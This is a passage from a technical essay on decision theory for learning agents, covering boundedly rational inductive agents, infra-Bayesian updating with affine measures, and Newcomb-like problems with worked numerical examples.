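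Such estimates are hard to train. If bets about untaken actions weren't void, only the market's own prices could settle them, and a rich trader who was wrong might take money from traders who were right. Demski would therefore like bets about an action that are void if the agent does something else, and whose prices needn't follow proofs about the action, but hasn't constructed them. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes giving traders a possible action as input and rewarding them for predicting what would follow from it.

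### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what reward an untaken option would have given. In each round, their agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. It doesn't have to describe the environment in any other way.

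The agent rejects a hypothesis in every round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. After some number of tests, the hypothesis's record is

Σ (reward − promise)

where the sum is over the tests so far. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
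- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, its tests must justify this: over the rounds of rejection, the hypothesis's record must fall without limit.

With the rewards in the first example divided by 10, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.5. If the agent keeps taking B and estimating 0.5, the hypothesis "take A, promise 0.9" always promises more, so the agent has to test it. Each test adds 0.1 to the hypothesis's record, so the record can't fall without limit, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.9. Its average reward must then also be at least 0.9, which requires taking A most of the time. The same argument applies to the hypothesis that promises exactly 1, whose record stays at zero, so the agent ends up taking A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

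An agent that compared hypotheses only by their average reward on tests could favor the worse one, because it might test them on different sets of options. Suppose each option is a number, and choosing it gives a reward of that size. One hypothesis recommends the largest number, and another recommends the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first only when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the second looks better because its average reward is 0.6 and the first's is 0.4. If hypotheses also make promises, the first can promise 0.9 when the options are 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent has to find out whether following it gives that reward.

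### An auction for control of the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. In round n, the i-th hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²).

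A bidder can't spend more than it has, so the agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance, which is about 16 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 a round. But each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even one that has failed many times can eventually afford another test. Tests of a bad hypothesis become rare, whereas an agent that explores 1 percent of the time never stops losing reward to exploration.

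Suppose "take B, promise 0.5" is first on the list and "take A, promise 1" is second. After four rounds, the second hypothesis has saved 0.52. It wins the fifth auction, receives 1, and can bid its full promise from then on. If that hypothesis were tenth on the list, and the hypotheses in between promised nothing, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.50. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) would shorten the wait to about 660 rounds, but the overestimation could then average as much as 0.033 a round over the first 10,000 rounds. The theorems concern behavior in the limit, and the criterion doesn't require a good decision by any particular round.

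The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it had only the same amount, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and could never test it.

### What these agents learn

The main guarantee is that if an efficient program can always identify an option and a minimum reward that the option is sure to give when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. A second theorem gives the same guarantee with the mean reward in place of the minimum, for rewards that are random or that the agent can't predict any better than if they were random. For example, suppose the agent can take a sure reward x or a bet on a distant binary digit of π, which gives 1 or 0. If it can't predict the digits, it learns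 to take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the sure reward when x is above 0.5.

The first guarantee also covers problems that refer to the agent itself. In one such problem, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice and the value of both options would always want to switch. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option. Its regret against the second option is 0.5 per round, and no deterministic agent can reduce its regret to zero in this problem.

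Randomizing can reduce regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that low regret is the right goal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two options and takes the first with probability p. The first option is worth 0.25 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second gets only 0.25 with no regret.

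Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play a game repeatedly, each earns, in the long run, at least what it could secure with a single fixed move. Conversely, for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than this, there are two such agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 by defecting, so the agents can settle on nearly constant cooperation and earn almost 3 each. The agents care only about the current round, whereas players in the usual theory of repeated games cooperate for fear of losing future rewards.

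The proof uses agents with a shared source of randomness. In most rounds both cooperate and test nothing. In the rest, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than its estimate (say 2.5), and the other makes whichever move is worst for the tester. "Defect, promise 5" then earns 1, so its record falls by 4 with each test. Cooperation is therefore consistent with the criterion, but two agents built separately might not reach it, and a pair that earns barely more than 1 each would also meet the criterion. In matching pennies, where the loser gets 0, no fixed move secures more than 0, so the guarantee is only 0 unless the agent can also choose to toss a coin that its opponent can't predict.

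Instead of a grain of truth, these results require the class to contain a hypothesis whose promises hold up whenever the agent follows it. This assumption is much weaker, but it excludes some of the cases where exploration was misleading. When the bonus depends on a market that can't predict the agent's tests, "take B, promise 104" earns about 6 on each test, so the agent is allowed to reject it. The agents also lack a logical inductor's coherent beliefs about mathematics, which obey the laws of probability in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that such agents could be built from logical inductors that randomize, and they ask whether a stronger criterion could guarantee both these results and coherent beliefs.

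The theory doesn't protect an agent from traps either. If a hypothesis keeps recommending the destructive button and predicting a higher reward than the agent's estimate, the criterion requires the agent to press it. The agent learns only to maximise the current round's reward, so harm to later rounds doesn't count against the hypothesis that caused it.

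## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and how they are updated

The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory care only about the current round's reward, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent plans for its whole future. It represents each partial hypothesis, such as "even bits are 0", by a set of probability distributions. Philosophers and economists had worked with such sets for decades before infra-Bayesianism. The hard part is working out how to update the set after an observation.

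### From imprecise probabilities to infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian has to give every question a precise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) repeats an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste. A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed.

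Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a rational person's beliefs can be a whole set of probability distributions, which he called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Levi meant that the person may have no exact probability in mind, rather than one they can't quite make out. Peter Walley built a theory of statistics on such sets in a 1991 book.

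In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and maximised the lowest expected utility across it. One of the axioms, which concerns hedging, is that a person who is indifferent between two bets considers letting a coin toss decide between them at least as good as either bet.

Vanessa Kosoy came to the idea from the grain of truth problem. In an early post she called partial hypotheses "incomplete models". For example, a model of two bits might require them to differ without specifying the probability that the first is 1. Her agent minimised its worst-case regret, and only later did she judge policies by their lowest expected reward. The agent had to fix its entire policy in advance because she had no satisfactory way to update the model. Her later paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete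 Models* extended logical induction and defensive forecasting to models of this kind, but it covered only prediction.

In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented a version for agents that act, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. According to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), Kosoy and Appel heard of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own. Gilboa and Schmeidler had also published an equivalent update rule in 1993. The main novelty was combining these ideas with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

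### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. For a single coin toss, it is just an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. The lower expectation of a reward function f over a credal set C is

E(f) = min Σ P(x) · f(x)

where the sum is over outcomes x and the minimum is over the distributions P in C. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.3, and one that pays 1 on tails has a lower expectation of 0.55. Together the two tickets are worth exactly 1, which is more than 0.3 + 0.55, because no single probability of heads is bad for both.

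"Closed" means the set includes its own boundary, so some distribution in the set always attains the minimum. "Convex" means the set includes every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages never changes a lower expectation, because an average of two numbers can't be lower than both.

Each policy leads to its own credal set over possible histories. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Appel and Kosoy describe this as a game against Murphy, an imaginary opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst distribution the hypothesis allows.

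Suppose an agent guesses each bit before it appears and earns 1 for each correct guess. For the hypothesis "even bits are 0", the credal set contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The agent guesses 0 on even bits and earns 1 each time. On odd bits, any deterministic rule for guessing earns 0 in the worst case, because the set includes a distribution under which that rule is always wrong. Guessing by tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected 1/2 on each odd bit, so the agent's guaranteed expected average is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4 per round.

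This value depends on a coin that Murphy can't control. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, policies are deterministic, and an agent that wants to randomise has to use a random number generator in the environment, which may be biased, insecure or missing. The hypothesis must therefore also specify that the coin is fair and that the odd bits don't depend on it. Without these conditions, the agent can guarantee only 1/2 per round.

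### A prior over partial hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses and a prior weight for each. It values a policy at

Σ w(h) · E_h(reward)

where w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h and E_h is the lower expectation over h's credal set. Murphy chooses the worst distribution within each hypothesis but can't change the weights.

Suppose the agent gives "even bits are 0" a weight of 1/1000 and puts the rest on a hypothesis that allows any sequence at all. It could toss a coin for every guess, which secures 1/2 per round under both hypotheses. Or it could guess 0 on even bits until one of them turns out to be 1, and toss a coin on even bits from then on. If there are n even bits to come, the second policy gains n/2 under the first hypothesis. Under the other hypothesis, the worst that can happen is that the first even bit is 1, which costs the agent half a point compared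 with tossing a coin. The second policy is therefore better whenever

(1/1000) · n/2 > (999/1000) · 1/2,

that is, when there are more than 999 even bits to come. An agent with a long enough future tests even a very improbable regularity if the test is cheap.

In a 2021 interview for his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected to Kosoy that a Bayesian could put a probability distribution over the members of the credal set and average them. Kosoy replied that any such average makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open, which is how the Bayesian learner in the earlier example came to neglect the even bits. A Bayesian agent can compute only simple distributions, so it is in effect certain that the whole world is simple, but an infra-Bayesian agent can believe that the even bits are simple while the odd bits are uncomputable.

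This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. The true environment no longer has to be one of the hypotheses, but it must satisfy one of them, and that hypothesis must be informative enough to be useful. If one even bit in a hundred is a 1, "even bits are 0" is false, and the agent in the example abandons it at the first exception and earns 1/2 per round from then on. To do better, it would need another hypothesis, such as "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.98, whatever came before". If that is true, the agent can secure (0.98 + 0.5)/2 = 0.74 per round. Without such a hypothesis in the class, the guarantee is only 1/2 per round.

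The weaker assumption helps an agent inside its world, such as Emmy, because she can check whether the even bits are 0 without simulating herself.

### Updating each distribution separately

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, shows what goes wrong. The urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. If y is the share of yellow balls in the urn, y can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and bets that pay 1 have these values:

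| Bet | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 − y | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 + y | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A maximin agent prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people in experiments make the same two choices. No Bayesian can, because the first choice requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later experiments found this pattern less often. It also reports an alternative explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who think people are applying a habit from everyday life, where somebody who offers a bet may be able to rig it.

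Now suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. Planning to bet on red is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1 − y), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black becomes (2/3 − y)/(1 − y), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the higher worst-case probability, so the agent bets on red, abandoning the plan it had made for exactly this case. An agent that foresaw this change would pay up to 1/3 before the draw to have someone hold it to the plan.

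A decision rule is dynamically consistent if the agent, after an observation, still wants to follow the plan it judged best beforehand. adamShimi identifies two pieces of information that are lost when the agent updates each distribution separately. The first is the probability each distribution assigned to the observation. A Bayesian uses this to shift weight between hypotheses, but separate updates rescale every distribution to a total probability of 1. The second is the reward the agent would have received if it had observed something else.

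An example from Appel and Kosoy shows that restoring the first isn't enough. Two environments start with a fair coin toss. The agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

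Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. If it also says "tails" after heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" after heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" every time is the better plan because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so the observation doesn't favour either. Saying "heads" now earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, saying "tails" earns the opposite, and the agent is indifferent between them. It no longer takes into account that COPY would have given it more reward after tails than REVERSE HEADS would have.

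### Affine measures and infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both pieces of information by attaching two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure consists of a probability distribution multiplied by a number λ ≥ 0, which gives a measure m, together with a constant b ≥ 0. Its value for a reward function f is

Σ m(x) · f(x) + b.

After an update, λ records the probability the distribution assigned to the agent's observations, and b records the expected reward from the branches those observations ruled out.

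An infradistribution is a set of affine measures that values each reward function by its lowest value over the set. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the set must meet these conditions:

- It is nonempty, closed and convex.
- It already includes every affine measure that could be added without changing any of the lowest values.
- Its lowest values change continuously with the reward function.
- A reward of 0 in every case has the value 0, and a reward of 1 in every case has the value 1.

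The second condition ensures that two sets that always lead to the same decisions count as the same hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy's full definition also allows measures that are negative in places, provided the constant is large enough to offset the negative part. Including them simplifies the proofs and never changes the lowest value.

A credal set is essentially the special case in which λ is 1 and b is 0 for every distribution that matters. Appel and Kosoy now recommend Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, over their own. It mostly uses credal sets and introduces the more general objects only at the end, under the newer name "supracontributions".

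An infradistribution can also be described without sets, as a rule that gives each reward function a value. Kosoy told Filan that she finds this version more elegant. Under an ordinary probability distribution, the value of an average of two reward functions is the average of their values, but under an infradistribution it may be higher. For the coin whose probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45, the tickets on heads and tails are worth 0.3 and 0.55, which average 0.425, but half of each ticket together pays 0.5 for certain. A rule comes from exactly one infradistribution if it allows such gains from averaging, never gives a larger reward a smaller value, varies continuously and meets the last condition above.

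### The update rule

To update on an observation, the agent changes each affine measure in the set in two ways:

- It sets m to zero on every history that the observation rules out.
- It adds to b the expected reward, under the old m, from those same histories.

The agent then rescales by subtracting the lowest value of a zero reward from every constant b, then dividing both m and b by the resulting value of a reward of 1. This does not change how the options rank.

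In the two-stage bet on Ellsberg's urn, each possible y starts as an ordinary distribution with a constant of 0. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, m keeps 1/3 for red and 2/3 − y for black. The yellow branch would have paid 1 with probability y, so the constant becomes y. The two bets are now worth

black: (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3
red: 1/3 + y, which is at worst 1/3.

These are the values the agent had when it planned, so it still bets on black. In general, updating preserves a policy's value. Under any given distribution, a policy's expected reward is the part from the branch that occurred plus the part from the branches that didn't, and the update only moves the second part into the constant.

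After heads, the constants are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as planned.

If the set contains only one distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Rescaling then gives Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the constants can differ, and this affects which distribution is worst for each option.

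The constants also depend on what the agent would have done in the other branches. If it had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". The update rule finds the best continuation given the rest of the policy, even if the rest is poor.

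### Stakes in branches that didn't occur

The agent's choice after "not yellow" depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. If yellow pays nothing, every constant stays at 0. Red is then worth 1/3 and black is worth 2/3 − y, which can be as low as 0, so the agent bets on red. If yellow pays c, the worst case is 1/3 for red and 2c/3 for black, so the agent switches to black when c passes 1/2, even though its evidence about the urn and the payoffs of the two remaining bets are unchanged.

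Any update rule that depends only on the evidence must therefore break the plan in one case or the other. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) compares two such rules. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every distribution. The agent then bets on red, which fits the plan only if yellow pays 1/2 or less. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable, which here means an urn with no yellow balls. The agent then bets on black, which fits the plan only if yellow pays 1/2 or more. Kovach's own rule falls between these two, keeping every distribution that made the observation probable enough. The agent bets on black if the threshold is more than half the highest probability and on red if it is lower, but in both cases its choice is the same whatever yellow pays.

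Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, warn that rival rules for updating sets of probability distributions often lead to incompatible conclusions. One odd effect they discuss is dilation, where an observation makes the agent's probabilities less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unrelated claim is true with a completely unknown probability x. A friend tells the agent whether "the coin landed heads" and the claim have the same truth value. If they do, the probability of heads becomes x, and if they don't, it becomes 1 − x. Because x is unknown, either answer widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

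An agent that updates each distribution separately would then take a sure 0.4 over a ticket that pays 1 on heads, whichever answer it heard. Before the answer, it would have preferred the ticket, so it would pay to avoid free information. With the infra-Bayesian rule, an agent that intends to keep the ticket after either answer does keep it. When the friend says "agree", the ticket is worth x/2 in the current branch and (1 − x)/2 in the other, which adds up to 1/2 for every x. But if the agent expects to take the 0.4 after "disagree", its best choice after "agree" is to take the 0.4 as well, so it has to consider both branches together to get the 1/2.

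Keeping to its original plan can make the agent refuse an offer that looks good after the update. Suppose that yellow pays nothing, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, and someone offers it a sure 0.99 in place of its bet on red. The agent refuses, even though the probability of red could now be as low as 1/3. As part of a plan made before the draw, the sure payment is worth 0.99 · (1 − y), where y is the fraction of yellow balls. This is 0.33 if two thirds of the balls are yellow, which is less than the 1/3 that the bet on red is worth. The agent is still protecting itself against an urn with 60 yellow balls, where it would receive the 0.99 only one time in three, although it now knows that the ball isn't yellow.

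After an update, an infradistribution is arguably no longer a belief about the ball. It is better understood as a summary of everything the agent needs to carry on with its plan. It still contains the evidence, since each y keeps its own measure, and the constants only affect how the agent weighs the possibilities when it acts. That answers the charge of wishful thinking, but it doesn't explain why the agent should still care about the plan. A Bayesian faces a similar question about why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's prior, but sticking to the plan never requires a Bayesian to give up 0.99 for a bet that may have only one chance in three of paying 1.

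The best reason to accept this drawback is that the guarantees apply to whole policies. If a designer wants an agent whose worst case is good as measured at the start, an agent that revises its plan halfway through is worse for that purpose. The starting point therefore matters a great deal. If the designer starts the plan after the draw instead of before it, the agent bets on red regardless of what yellow would have paid. Filan asked Kosoy what someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism at forty should do. She hadn't considered the question before, but her intuitive answer was that the person should choose as if they had been infra-Bayesian from birth and had, for some reason, behaved differently until then.

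To apply the update rule, the agent also has to know what it would have earned in branches it never saw, and adamShimi notes that the rule doesn't include a method for computing this.

### Whether maximin is too pessimistic

A maximin agent facing Ellsberg's urn prefers a sure 0.01 to a bet on black, because the urn might contain no black balls. When choices are repeated, this caution can stop an agent from learning anything. For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines that each pay 1 with an unknown probability, using a single credal set that allows every pair of probabilities. In the worst case neither machine ever pays, so every policy has a value of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer a machine that has paid out in 90 of 100 rounds. Kosoy rejected maximin for this reason in an early post.

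The problem also arises in statistics. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study a planner who must decide whether to adopt a policy when even unlimited data would only narrow its effect to a range. For example, a trial in one city may not show how much the effect differs in another. They prove that in a large class of such problems with normally distributed data, ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin.

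Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent applies maximin only within each hypothesis and averages over hypotheses using its prior. For the slot machines, the class could include "the first machine pays with probability at least 0.8 in every round", the same claim about the second machine, and others with different thresholds. A policy that tries both machines and then stays with the better one does well under each of these hypotheses, so the agent uses the data. The earlier agent that gave "even bits are 0" a weight of 1/1000 tested that hypothesis for the same reason.

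This works, but what the agent can learn depends on how the designer divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. With one large set, the agent learns nothing about the slot machines, while with many small ones it learns which machine is better. The weights also bring back the precise probabilities that credal sets were supposed to avoid, though one can defend them without treating them as beliefs. If the agent's regret, averaged with the prior, is at most R, its regret under a hypothesis of weight w is at most R/w. The weights then represent how much regret the designer will tolerate if each hypothesis is true.

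Averaging also lets the agent ignore a hypothesis that predicts no reward from tomorrow on, whatever the agent does. Such a hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. It still has some influence if the agent's choices today would affect today's reward.

Another response is to change the decision rule. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst case and the best case. With a weight of 0.4 on the worst case, the bet on black is worth 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.4, which is more than the 1/3 for red. A maximin agent with a smaller credal set makes the same choice. If it thinks that at most 4/15 of the balls are yellow, the bet on black is worth at least 2/3 − 4/15 = 0.4. Any such average can be matched by shrinking the credal set, so a maximin agent need not be pessimistic if its credal sets are narrow enough. But the smaller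 set depends on the rewards at stake, so it doesn't describe only the urn.

Minimising worst-case regret, as in Kosoy's early post, can require an agent to randomise. If it must bet on red or black, and either bet could turn out worse than the other by 1/3, the agent does best to toss a coin, which halves the largest possible regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues find something similar in their treatment problems. When the data leave the effect uncertain enough, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret, and all of them sometimes randomise.

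Maximin also has the technical advantage that agents can learn with it. For some natural classes of partial hypotheses, a single policy does nearly as well in the long run as if the agent had known from the start which hypothesis was true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025, first author Appel) bounds how much reward the agent loses while learning. Agents can also learn this way with Hurwicz's averages. Learning can fail if the agent instead adds the worst cases of two different rewards and Murphy can choose a different distribution for each. Nobody has yet determined exactly which decision rules allow this kind of learning.

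## Environments that predict the agent

An ordinary environment responds to what the agent has done. Some environments also respond to the agent's policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving will probably do better, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, some will cut them off, so trips take longer and part of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured careful driving among people who didn't expect it, but the result doesn't carry over to people who do.

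An environment can contain a copy of the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that runs such a copy to compute what the agent would do now if all its past rewards had been zero.

### Newcomb's problem for an ordinary learner

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Two-boxing gives $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, yet agents who one-box end up far richer.

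In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any randomizing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, and the expected rewards are

one-boxing: 1,000,000p
two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

A value-based learner estimates the reward of each action from experience and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. At p = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000, so the learner starts to two-box more often. This lowers p, which reduces both rewards, but two-boxing remains worth $1,000 more. When p reaches 0.01, the agent earns about $11,000 a round, and its earnings are still falling toward $1,000. In an ordinary environment, the immediate reward of an action doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take it, so switching to the better action can't make both actions worse.

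Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The result assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and that it eventually almost always takes the action it estimates to be best. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

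A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could end up always one-boxing, but only by luck.

If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy. A learner that takes the action that looks best except when it explores never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy can't converge. A learner that makes its choice gradually less random can do better. In a variant where the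 best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues' simulated learners reliably found that policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem where even this kind of learner never converges.

These failures depend on the predictor responding to the policy. If it instead guesses the agent's actual action with a fixed accuracy of 99 percent, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem, and an ordinary learner will one-box. A learner can also avoid the failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider.

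### Two predictions as two environments

Infra-Bayesian agents also evaluate whole policies, but this isn't enough if their hypotheses leave out the link between policy and prediction. Suppose an agent treats the two possible predictions as two environments and assigns them no probabilities:

| Policy | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
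| Two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under plain maximin the agent two-boxes, because its worst case is then 1,000 rather than 0. But a perfect predictor never leaves the box empty for an agent that one-boxes or fills it for an agent that two-boxes, so the 0 and the 1,001,000 in the table can't occur.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a later part of the sequence in which Appel and Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism, excludes these cases with the Nirvana trick. An agent that contradicts the prediction built into an environment observes Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. The 0 and the 1,001,000 in the table both become infinite, so neither can be a worst case. The worst-case reward is now 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

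The same method works for other environments that depend on the policy. The designer makes one copy of the environment for each possible policy, and an agent that departs from a copy's policy goes to Nirvana. Murphy then has to pick a copy that predicts the agent correctly. The agent has no reason to chase the infinite reward, because the theory requires that for every policy, Murphy can pick an environment in which the agent never reaches Nirvana.

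### Belief functions and pseudocausality

A belief function describes the same problem without Nirvana. It assigns each policy a set of affine measures over the histories that the policy could produce. In Newcomb's problem, it assigns one-boxing only the outcome of getting $1,000,000 and two-boxing only the outcome of getting $1,000.

The definition has several technical conditions, including that policy changes in the distant future have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows a predictor that fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but rules out one that fills it only if it expects the agent to one-box forever. Appel and Kosoy use the condition to prove that a best policy exists.

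To turn a belief function B back into a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana, they need a further condition, pseudocausality. For any two policies π and π′:

If an affine measure is in B(π), and π′ could also produce every history to which the measure gives positive weight, then the measure is also in B(π′).

Under this condition, if a sequence of events can happen to an agent with one policy, it can also happen to an agent with another policy that would have acted the same way throughout. What the agent would have done in situations that had no chance of arising makes no difference. The original Newcomb's problem meets the condition because one-boxing and two-boxing never produce the same history.

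### When the agent can see into the box

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* compares two forms of it. In the first, a perfect predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. The four policies have these values:

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Actual reward | Worst case with Nirvana |
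|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If an agent has the second policy, Murphy can choose an environment whose built-in prediction is that the agent always two-boxes. The box is then empty, so the agent two-boxes as predicted and gets $1,000. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. The agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that would really earn $1 million and one that would earn $1,000.

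The problem isn't pseudocausal. The history "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible for an agent that always two-boxes, and an agent with the second policy would have acted the same way in it. Pseudocausality therefore requires this history to be possible for the second agent too, but it isn't, because a perfect predictor would have filled that agent's box.

In the other form, the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. A false prediction would be disproved here, because if the predictor expected this agent to two-box on seeing an empty box, it would leave the box empty and the agent would take only that box.

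In the first form, the agent must give up $1,000 in a good situation to make that situation possible, and a false prediction can keep the agent from ever reaching it. In the second form, the agent must be willing to give up $1,000 in a bad situation so that the situation never arises.

### The relation to updateless decision theory

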